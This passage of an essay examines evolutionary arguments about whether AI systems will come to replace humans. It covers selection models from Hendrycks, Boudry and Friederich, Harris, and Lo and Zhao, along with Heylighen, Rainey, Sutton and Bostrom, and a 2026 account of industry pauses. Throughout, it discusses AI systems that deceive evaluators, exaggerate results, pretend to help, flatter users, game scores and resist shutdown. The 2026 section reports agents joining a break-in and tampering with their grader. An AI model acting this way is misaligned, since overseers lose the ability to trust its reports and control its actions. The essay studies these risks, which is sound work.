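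Contracts are the weaker of these protections, because they work only if an AI system wants what the contract offers and someone can tell whether it has done the work. People's preferences clearly matter, and Hendrycks accounts for them. He lists usefulness among the traits that help a system spread, but adds that merely appearing useful can also help.

A very simple model shows that the disagreement depends on whether people remove rule-breaking AI systems faster than they spread. Suppose one AI system in 100 breaks rules when doing so is profitable. The number of law-abiding copies stays constant, while the number of rule-breakers grows by 10 per cent each time companies update their systems, because rule-breakers earn more. Rule-breakers become the majority after 49 updates, or in about a year if companies update every week. But if people find and withdraw a tenth of the rule-breakers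 at each update, their number falls by 1 per cent each time (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and they slowly disappear.

Competition can therefore favour either kind of system. The result depends on how much a system gains by breaking rules, how often people detect it and whether they then withdraw the system. An owner who profits from the rule-breaking has little reason to withdraw it.

### Breeding AI systems

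In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich object that he changes what he means by natural selection partway through his argument. To show that selection will act on AI systems, he uses Lewontin's conditions, which hold even if a farmer picks every animal that breeds. But to show that selection leads to selfishness, he relies on cases where nobody picks, such as the male lion that kills cubs fathered by rivals so that the cubs' mother will mate with him sooner. Lewontin's conditions therefore establish only that there will be selection of some kind, not the blind selection that his argument for selfishness requires.

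Domesticated selection can have the opposite result. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people have prevented aggressive dogs from breeding, often by killing them. Dogs vary in temperament, inherit it, and differ in how many puppies they leave, so Lewontin's conditions hold. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. If developers try to remove systems that are deceitful or seek power, those traits will be a disadvantage.

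AI designers can also replace a whole system at once and partly predict what a change will do, whereas biological mutations are mostly small and arise without foresight. Developers copy ideas across different lines of AI systems, which makes natural selection a less useful explanation but does not clearly make the outcome safer. A lion's tendency to kill cubs can spread only through its descendants, but a profitable way of evading regulators or a good safety technique could spread to every company in the AI industry within weeks.

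Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix, where he argues that people who select AI systems under competitive pressure are hardly choosing freely, because they have to pick whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that the kind of selection determines which traits will spread.

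The history of meat chickens supports both sides. Breeding companies deliberately selected birds for rapid growth. Farmers who kept slower-growing birds had higher costs than their competitors, so fast-growing breeds took over, and many of these birds have trouble walking. Foresight did not prevent a result that many people find cruel. But people, unlike wild animals, can agree to change what selection favours. Dutch supermarkets later agreed to stop selling fresh chicken from the fastest-growing breeds, which they could do because people still controlled which birds farmers raised.

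### Domesticated does not mean safe

Breeders sometimes want dangerous animals. Boudry and Friederich mention the American Bully XL, a powerful dog that can endanger even its owner, and note that an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Such weapons would still be domesticated as long as people controlled which versions the army built.

Even harmless-looking goals can produce systems that are indifferent to everyone except their owners. Suppose companies use AI agents to buy land for data centres and keep the agents that get the best sites at the lowest prices. The agents obey the law and do what their owners want, but they have no reason to consider the tenant farmers who will lose their fields, because the farmers are not the customers. Moravec expected humans to disappear through this price mechanism, which doesn't require blind selection or a selfish machine.

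Domestication therefore answers the fear that AI systems will pursue survival for its own sake better than it answers the fear of displacement. Step 5 depends on whether the people who control AI systems, or the voters and governments who can restrain them, want to protect those who would lose their land and income.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers want to survive their flights, so an airline with a bad safety record loses business to its competitors. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Better engineering and international regulation also made flying safer.

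Their other example is nuclear power, where standards rose even though critics had predicted that competing companies would cut corners to build cheap reactors. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than almost any other source, even counting the major accidents.

The two industries became safer for somewhat different reasons. Airline customers are on board the plane, so they mostly want what safety requires. A nuclear accident mostly harms people who live nearby, whether or not they buy the electricity, and their protection depends more on regulators. AI systems that benefit their users but harm other people resemble reactors in this respect. Boudry and Friederich also cite analysts who think nuclear regulation became strict enough to hold the industry back. Governments that believe they are in an AI race may not accept regulation that slows their own AI industry.

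Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences between reactors and AI. Reactors can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, such as losing their coolant, whereas AI could cause harm in many ways that regulators might not foresee. AI systems are also opaque, even to the people who build them. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, although some of their potatoes were poisonous. Breeders can therefore select for a trait without understanding what causes it, as long as they can recognise it.

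### What if AI systems deceive the breeder?

An AI system that understood how developers chose between systems might realise that they would reject a selfish one, and so pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need a selfish motive to pretend in this way, so the pretence can't explain where the motive came from. They add that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and effectively selecting against it, and they have seen no convincing reason to expect that.

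They accept that deception could cause a catastrophe in other ways. Their first answer is sound if "deception" means a plan to hide selfish goals, but deception can begin without such a plan. Suppose people rate two versions of an AI system on reports they do not have time to check, and one version tends to exaggerate what it has achieved. It gets better ratings, so developers build the next version from it. People have then selected for systems that mislead them, even though no system in this example cares about its own survival.

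The domestication analogy is also weaker for intelligence than for most traits that farmers breed for, such as milk yield. An AI system that is better at reasoning and persuasion may also be better at working out what its evaluators want to see, whereas giving more milk doesn't help a cow mislead the farmer.

AI systems remain domesticated, in Boudry and Friederich's sense, as long as people decide which ones get copied. But people also need accurate information about the systems they select, and selecting for intelligence could make that information less reliable even if people keep full control over copying.

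### Harris's model of self-designing AI

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Harris (2026) presents the kind of formal model that Cowen had asked for on Marginal Revolution. In the model, AI programs create variation by designing their successors. People control selection by setting each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power its successors receive.

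Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that selection raises average fitness in the simpler case where offspring are identical to their parents. In the version of this theorem that Harris derives from the Price equation, the rise in one generation equals the variance of fitness divided by its average. If half of a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half has a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5 in one generation.

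The assumption behind this theorem does not hold for self-designing programs, because a successor may have little in common with the program that designed it. Harris represents all possible designs as an infinite branching tree on which programs move only forwards. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise, and it can fall to zero if each program designs a worse successor.

A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent". Suppose programs A and B start in equal numbers. A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. People choosing for immediate results would have picked A, but nearly all later programs would descend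 from B.

Harris then adds the conditions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, perhaps one in a hundred, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever makes copies of itself. A bad redesign can then never eliminate a good design, and almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any line can reach.

Selection for fitness is welcome only if fitness reflects what people value. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive the people who evaluate it. If the two evolve independently, selection pushes both to their maximum. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. Even if only one program in 100 starts out fully deceptive, and all of them are equally capable, deceptive programs will be the majority after 18 generations.

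This result counters part of Boudry and Friederich's argument about deception. Deception spreads in the model even though the programs need no selfish motive and people control how much the programs reproduce. But Harris assumes that deception gives programs an advantage. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough to give them less computing power than honest ones, honest programs would spread instead under the same equations. The model also leaves out the possibility that people change their behaviour once they notice a problem, as Boudry and Friederich expect developers to do.

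Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined task, because these leave no human judge to deceive. Programs might still score well without doing what people wanted. Hendrycks describes an AI system that did this without deception in a boat-racing game. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, but it scored more points than systems that raced properly.

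If there is no limit to the harm one program can do, a single bad program could outweigh all the good ones, even when nearly every program is close to maximum fitness. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of their designs, both of which could matter a great deal. It is most useful for showing that choosing which systems run does not by itself let people control what those systems become.

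### Selected for usefulness

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) argues that selection will make AI systems submissive. He starts with why living things care about anything. An organism must keep producing and repairing its own parts or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given animals many internal checks that steer them away from danger before it kills them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous.

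A large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, has no such process to maintain. If its electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore it. It produces answers for users, who supply its goals. Heylighen argues that users select AI systems for usefulness, as they do other technologies, and that training does the same faster by reinforcing responses that people like. He concludes that nothing in this selection would give AI systems a desire for power.

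Heylighen expects a different danger, that AI systems will flatter their users. Chatbots have already encouraged some people in paranoid or suicidal thinking by agreeing with them. Hendrycks similarly predicts that systems may spread by appearing useful. They expect some of the same behaviour, although Hendrycks calls it selfish and Heylighen calls it the opposite.

Heylighen's argument is a good reason not to assume that AI systems share the drives of animals, but it is less reassuring about systems that do long tasks on their own. Someone who tells an agent to keep a website running wants it to deal with a power failure, so an agent that protects its access to electricity is more useful, and it would be protecting itself on its owner's instructions. An agent that is useful to its owner also may not be useful to other people. The land-buying agents, for example, were extremely useful to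 the companies that owned them.

### How far does human control go today?

AI systems already help design their successors, but people still decide which systems to run. Harris wrote in April 2026 that humans still controlled computing resources. Developers choose which models to train and release, and they can withdraw a model that runs only on their own computers. They have much less control over models that anyone can download, because they can't recall the copies. People decide whether to run each copy, but nobody oversees all of them.

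AI agents have sometimes acted outside the limits their developers set. To become feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, they would also have to reproduce without human supervision, as stray dogs do. That would require a continuing supply of computing power. For natural selection to change them, their copies would also have to differ in ways that later copies inherited. Most computer viruses spread without people's consent but do not evolve much, because they have no source of new variation.

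Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they competed for computing time and money over many generations without human control. Selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. Boudry and Friederich illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge area and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes more of them, and the robots become steadily smarter and deadlier.

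Even then, selection might not stay blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AI systems would plan their own development, much as people came to control the breeding of farm animals, and wonder why such systems would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. But one system's foresight does not give it control over its rivals. As in Lewontin's bank run, each system might foresee the harm and still do best by competing. AI systems could end such a competition only by making and enforcing an agreement, and people might have no part in it.

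Companies could also give up control over reproduction gradually. A company might first let an AI system recommend which of several new versions to keep, then stop checking the recommendations because they had always been good. A manager could still overrule the system but would no longer know when to do so.

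## Could humans last alongside a more capable population?

Machines that need people in order to exist might still not look after them. Butler thought this dependence would make machines treat people kindly, but every fishing crew depends on fish, and a crew that leaves some in the sea may only lose them to another crew.

Lo and Zhao (2026) turn Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They ask whether natural selection would favour AI systems that help people, whether that help would last, and whether it would be enough for humans to survive.

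### Helping as insurance

The model's basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour form an AI lineage, such as one company's family of AI models. In each cycle of training and release, which might last three months to a year, an instance either provides a service to people or spends everything it earns on more instances of itself. Providing the service uses a fraction c of the instance's resources.

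Helping people does not by itself give an AI lineage an advantage over its competitors. Healthier and richer people can support more AI systems of every kind, so a lineage that helps them spends its own resources while its competitors share the benefit.

However, instances of one lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can stop them all. In the model, this happens with probability p in each cycle, and people then choose which instances to restore. If they mostly restore those that helped them, a lineage that helps people grows a little more slowly in ordinary cycles but survives these failures.

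Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of cycles and helping takes 10 per cent of an instance's resources. People restore every helpful instance and no others, and lineages can't repair themselves. In an ordinary cycle, the number of unhelpful instances grows by 10 per cent. The table shows lineages that start with 1,000 instances and go through 50 cycles, including one failure.

| Share of instances that help | Instances after 50 cycles |
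|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 7,900 |
| 30% | 7,200 |
| 50% | 4,300 |
| 100% | 600 |

A lineage does best when only some of its instances help. With no helpers, it dies in the failure. If every instance helps, the lineage survives the failure intact but shrinks by 1 per cent in every ordinary cycle.

Because populations multiply from cycle to cycle, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run. If people provide only restoration, this growth rate is:

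p × log[(1 − s)h + q + f(2s − 1)h] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − fc)]

Here f is the share of instances that help, and m is the number of instances that an unhelpful one turns into in an ordinary cycle. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures their accuracy. The number of instances that each restoration saves is h, and q is the number that the lineage saves by itself, per instance. The share of helpers that maximises growth is:

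f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + q/h) ÷ (2s − 1)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best share is 0 or 1, respectively. The first term, p/c, is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with the cost of helping. The rest is the protection a lineage can get without helping, either because people restore the wrong instances or because it repairs itself.

### How accurate do people have to be?

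In the example, the best share is 20 per cent if people judge AI systems without mistakes, 15 per cent if they are 95 per cent accurate, and 8 per cent if they are 90 per cent accurate. Below about 85.5 per cent accuracy, selection favours giving people no help at all.

More reliable computers make this worse, because they make insurance less valuable. If failures were ten times rarer, the best share would be at most 2 per cent, and people would have to be about 98 per cent accurate to get any help.

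People can also reward helpful systems in ordinary cycles, for instance with money or chips. Selection favours lineages in which every instance helps if (2s − 1) × B is at least c, where s is accuracy, c is the cost of helping, and B is the reward, with B and c measured as fractions of what an instance earns. If helping costs 10 per cent and accuracy is 75 per cent, the reward must be at least 20 per cent. This seems better than waiting for failures, but people need something to pay with, and a premise of the successor argument is that they will have nothing left.

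### When AI systems can repair themselves

A lineage has less incentive to help people if it can repair itself. Using the figures above, Lo and Zhao calculate that helping is no longer worthwhile once the lineage's own repair is about 0.20 times as effective as human restoration, however accurate people are. For example, if people could save all of a lineage's instances after a failure and the lineage could save a fifth of them itself, it would do best by ignoring people. If people are 95 per cent accurate, the threshold falls to 0.13.

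Lineages can also spend resources on repair instead of helping. In the example, an instance that spends 10 per cent of its resources on helping gains one restored instance in a failure. If the same 10 per cent spent on backups saved more than one instance, selection would favour backups and no helping. The switch from helping to backups is sudden because selection in the model favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources.

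Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any better technology. Suppose people can restore a total of 1,000 instances after a failure, and AI lineages can repair 1 per cent of their own. Once there are about 20,000 instances, each one's share of human help is too small to be worth earning, even though people still save about five times as many instances as the lineages do. If AI lineages can keep growing without people, their growth eventually ends this cooperation permanently.

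### Who checks the machines?

People have to spend time and money to find out which AI systems help them. In the model, some humans do this checking and have slightly fewer children as a result, while the rest respond to AI systems at random. If helpful AI benefits everyone equally, whether or not they check, then checking is a public good. Those who don't check leave more descendants, so checking dies out and the help disappears.

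In the worked example, at least 71 per cent of people would have to check without error before selection favoured any help. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can sustain itself, but only once enough people already do it. Below that number, checkers lose more than they gain by checking.

This is the least realistic part of the model. Few people inspect their own food for bacteria, because taxpayers fund inspectors to do it. A law can establish such a system within a year, whereas a change in inherited habits would take many generations. But free-riding can also happen through politics, since voters who have seen no accidents for years may want to spend the inspectors' budget on something else.

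### Is some help enough?

Selection could favour some help for humans, but too little for them to survive. In the model, helpful AI instances raise human population growth and unhelpful ones lower it, and both effects get stronger as AI systems multiply relative to people. If these effects have no limit, the share of instances that must help for humans to survive is the harm from an unhelpful instance divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from a helpful one.

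Suppose a helpful instance does nine times as much good as an unhelpful one does harm. Then at least 10 per cent of instances must help for the good to offset the harm. In the example, people who are 90 per cent accurate get help from only 8 per cent of instances, so humans eventually die out if the AI population can outgrow them without their support. People must be about 91.5 per cent accurate to get enough help, and 85.5 per cent accurate to get any.

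Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming that AI lineages couldn't repair themselves and that people gave no rewards. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them. A reward worth 20 per cent of an instance's earnings raised this to 36.4 per cent. With more frequent failures, more accurate people, help that took fewer resources and a lower required share, the figure was 99.7 per cent even without rewards. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so none of these figures is a probability that humans will survive. They mainly show how much the outcome depends on values that nobody has measured.

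The outcome can also depend on luck. If a larger human population can restore more AI systems, human growth makes it more worthwhile for AI systems to help humans, which leads to further growth. Decline can likewise lead to further decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of this process from the same starting point, varying only when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of the simulations, AI systems became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations. Of the two runs they describe in detail, humans did well in the one with five failures in the first generation and headed for extinction in the one with a single failure.

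### If machines always needed people

Butler's conjecture is strongest when AI lineages can't repair themselves at all. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer AI systems, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. The AI population then does less harm to humans, and they recover. In one simulation, AI systems multiplied and humans declined, then the AI population collapsed. Humans became numerous again, and AI systems started to multiply once more. Lo and Zhao prove that under these assumptions the human population never converges to zero.

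The proof is less comforting than it sounds because its equations allow fractions of people, so a population could fall to a thousandth of a person and still recover. Real populations die out well before that, as the simulations of small Neanderthal groups showed. Humans could also go through centuries of repeated population crashes.

The assumption also conflicts with step 2 of the successor argument, because repairing machines is productive work. Once machines could do these repairs better than people, they would depend on people only if somebody arranged it, for example by requiring human approval before a failed system could restart. The machines' owners would have a reason to remove that requirement, because it would prolong outages.

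### What the model leaves out

In the main model, the instances of a lineage act independently, so some can be helpful and others unhelpful. Copies of one AI system might instead all behave alike. If they do, the best strategy is usually for all of them to help or for none to, and the limit on self-repair in the worked example falls from 0.20 to about 0.006. Almost any ability to recover without people would then end the help.

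Lo and Zhao also usually assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever selection favours. They assume the effects of AI on human population growth instead of deriving them from food, land or wages, and they assume that the human population always grows when there is no AI, despite today's low birth rates. The AI systems in their model don't plan ahead or try to influence the people who judge them. The model therefore can't establish when people would be safe, but it does show a serious gap in Butler's reasoning, since machines that depend on people will not necessarily do better by helping them.

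### Becoming one individual

Humans might also last by merging with the more capable population. Evolution has several times combined independent living things into a new kind of individual. For example, the cells of animals and plants descend from one microbe that took in another. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, examines whether humans and AI could combine similarly. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises an earlier paper on the idea by Rainey, who works there, and Michael Hochberg. In one future they describe, humans provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information.

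Lewontin's conditions would have to apply to humans and AI systems as a combination, so the two would have to reproduce together and pass on what made their partnership different from others. Relying heavily on AI would not be enough. In Rainey's simplest example, institutions give each child an AI system derived from the ones their parents used. Some family partnerships would then leave more descendants than others.

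Companies could develop in a similar way. If a firm stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit staff there. Competition would favour the combinations of system and staff that spread best, and Rainey expects those combinations to select and keep workers who follow the system's decisions. This could happen much faster than selection among families, which would take centuries because a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years.

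Partnership is only one possible result. Rainey also discusses contagious cancers, such as a tumour that began as one dog's own cells and now spreads between dogs as a parasite. AI systems also come from humans, and that wouldn't stop them from harming us.

The microbe that became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies most of its energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same essential but subordinate position in a merger, even though they started the process. Hochberg is less worried. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes him as saying that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because the parts also lost some autonomy in earlier mergers, but those mergers produced more complex and stable forms of organisation.

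If survival means having descendants, mitochondria have been very successful, with hundreds or thousands in many human cells. But none of them can live independently, and being essential doesn't protect a part forever. In 2016, biologists reported that a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* had lost its mitochondria completely, apparently after acquiring bacterial genes that took over their last essential task.

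If humans merged with AI systems, that would show that they need not die out, but not that they could keep control. Whether a merger counts as survival depends on what remains of the people in it. Someone with a pacemaker relies on a machine every second and is still fully a person. It would be harder to say that humanity had survived if selection over many generations had left only people who did what their AI systems decided.

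### Sutton's four steps

Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. The four reasons he later gave Patel for calling it inevitable were:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
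3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton's claim that intelligence brings power is too general. The most intelligent people seldom run countries, and the more intelligent species has not consistently had the advantage when species have met. The claim is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between people and gorillas. Even then, it would not establish that humans will die out, and Sutton does not claim that they will.

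Of the four reasons, the lack of coordination gives the weakest support for the claim that succession is inevitable. It is a fair description of today's politics, but it would have to remain true for as long as succession was avoidable. The other reasons also depend on it, since governments could agree to restrict the research or limit the power they gave to AI systems, even without a consensus on how to run the world. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the three decades since Dolly the sheep, although no world government exists to prevent it. AI is a much harder case because it offers far more money and military power.

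Sutton treats disunity as a fact, and he also recommends some of it. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, he advises decentralised cooperation rather than centralised control based on fear. He told Patel that change should be voluntary, which makes sense only if people can refuse it.

His other remarks raise doubts about the biological version of the successor argument. He expects AI systems to design other AI systems, which may never replicate, so their traits would spread by design rather than by blind selection. He also thinks an AI that sent out copies of itself to learn would risk being corrupted when it took back their knowledge, which might carry viruses or hidden goals. If so, successors could have trouble trusting even their own copies and need institutions to control one another, as people do.

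### Changing what selection favours

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shared much of the pessimism about competition but thought the bad outcome was avoidable. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined a future in which minds that spend some time on friendship, art or play lose out to minds that only work and copy themselves, until nothing that people value is left. He proposed global coordination to change which traits help minds survive and multiply. This would require a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

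The ownership example from the discussion of land shows how such a remedy might work. In that example, human wealth grew by 7 per cent a year and the wealth of machine-run firms by 10 per cent. An annual tax of about 2.7 per cent on the firms' wealth would cut their growth to 7 per cent, so humans would keep their half of the total wealth even if the government wasted all the revenue. If humans received the revenue, a tax of about 1.4 per cent would be enough to preserve their share.

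As with any heavy tax on capital, a country that refused to join could outgrow the rest. Suppose it started with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and its wealth grew by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 7 per cent. It would hold about 14 per cent of the total after a century and more than half after 167 years. One holdout would therefore eventually undo the policy, but the other countries would have decades to respond, or much less time if growth were faster.

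A world authority strong enough to enforce this could also oppress people, perhaps permanently. AI systems with foresight might instead end the competition themselves, as Boudry and Friederich suggest, but humans might not like the terms.

Hendrycks also thinks escaping Darwinian pressure is possible, and proposes combining several imperfect safeguards. Developers could train AI systems to weigh several moral theories, as a parliament weighs the views of different parties. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and use AI to inspect the inner workings of other AI. If four such safeguards each independently missed a fifth of dangerous systems, only about one in 600 would get past all of them. But if the same deception worked against all four, one in five would get through.

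Hendrycks also proposes an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and humans that would stop any single system from seizing power. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, or if the AI members turned against the humans. He therefore wants the coalition to depend on people, although he doubts that people have much to offer it. Developers could build AI systems that need human wellbeing to work properly, but he expects selection to eventually produce systems that get around this need, so he sees the design as a way to gain time.

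Punishing unhelpful systems has limits too. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people penalise AI systems that they judge unhelpful by reducing their reproduction, and these judgements are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Helping people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Selection favours real help only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A smaller penalty favours systems that ignore people, and a larger one favours pretenders, because helpful systems are sometimes penalised by mistake and successful pretenders never are.

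The effects of control may persist for a while after it ends, so people in the next generation might reasonably conclude that it was no longer necessary. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people stopped imposing penalties but still favoured helpful systems after failures. The share of helpful behaviour averaged at least 87 per cent over the next human generation, but eventually fell to between 20 and 48 per cent.

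### Restraint in 2026

An incident in July 2026 tested Sutton's claim about coordination in practice. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were taking part in an evaluation when some 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lo and Zhao note that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It released a new model the day after that post.

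On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

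Later in September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Two days later, Google announced a new frontier model, with access restricted at first.

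Governments did little to limit the competition. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI. The United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

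By early October, companies had shown that they would accept costly delays, but mostly after trouble with their own systems, and they had no binding agreement on pace. Semafor had reported in February that if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. A company with that policy might stop if its rivals stopped too, so a reliable way to check whether they had could make a large difference. The outside evaluators could provide one if they also reported to someone other than the company they worked in.

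A few months without an agreement is weak evidence that rivals will never reach one. The first nuclear test was in 1945, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not agree to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. France and China stayed out of the treaty, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980. Atmospheric testing took 35 years to end, but a country that kept testing did not get better at it every few months, as AI companies do.
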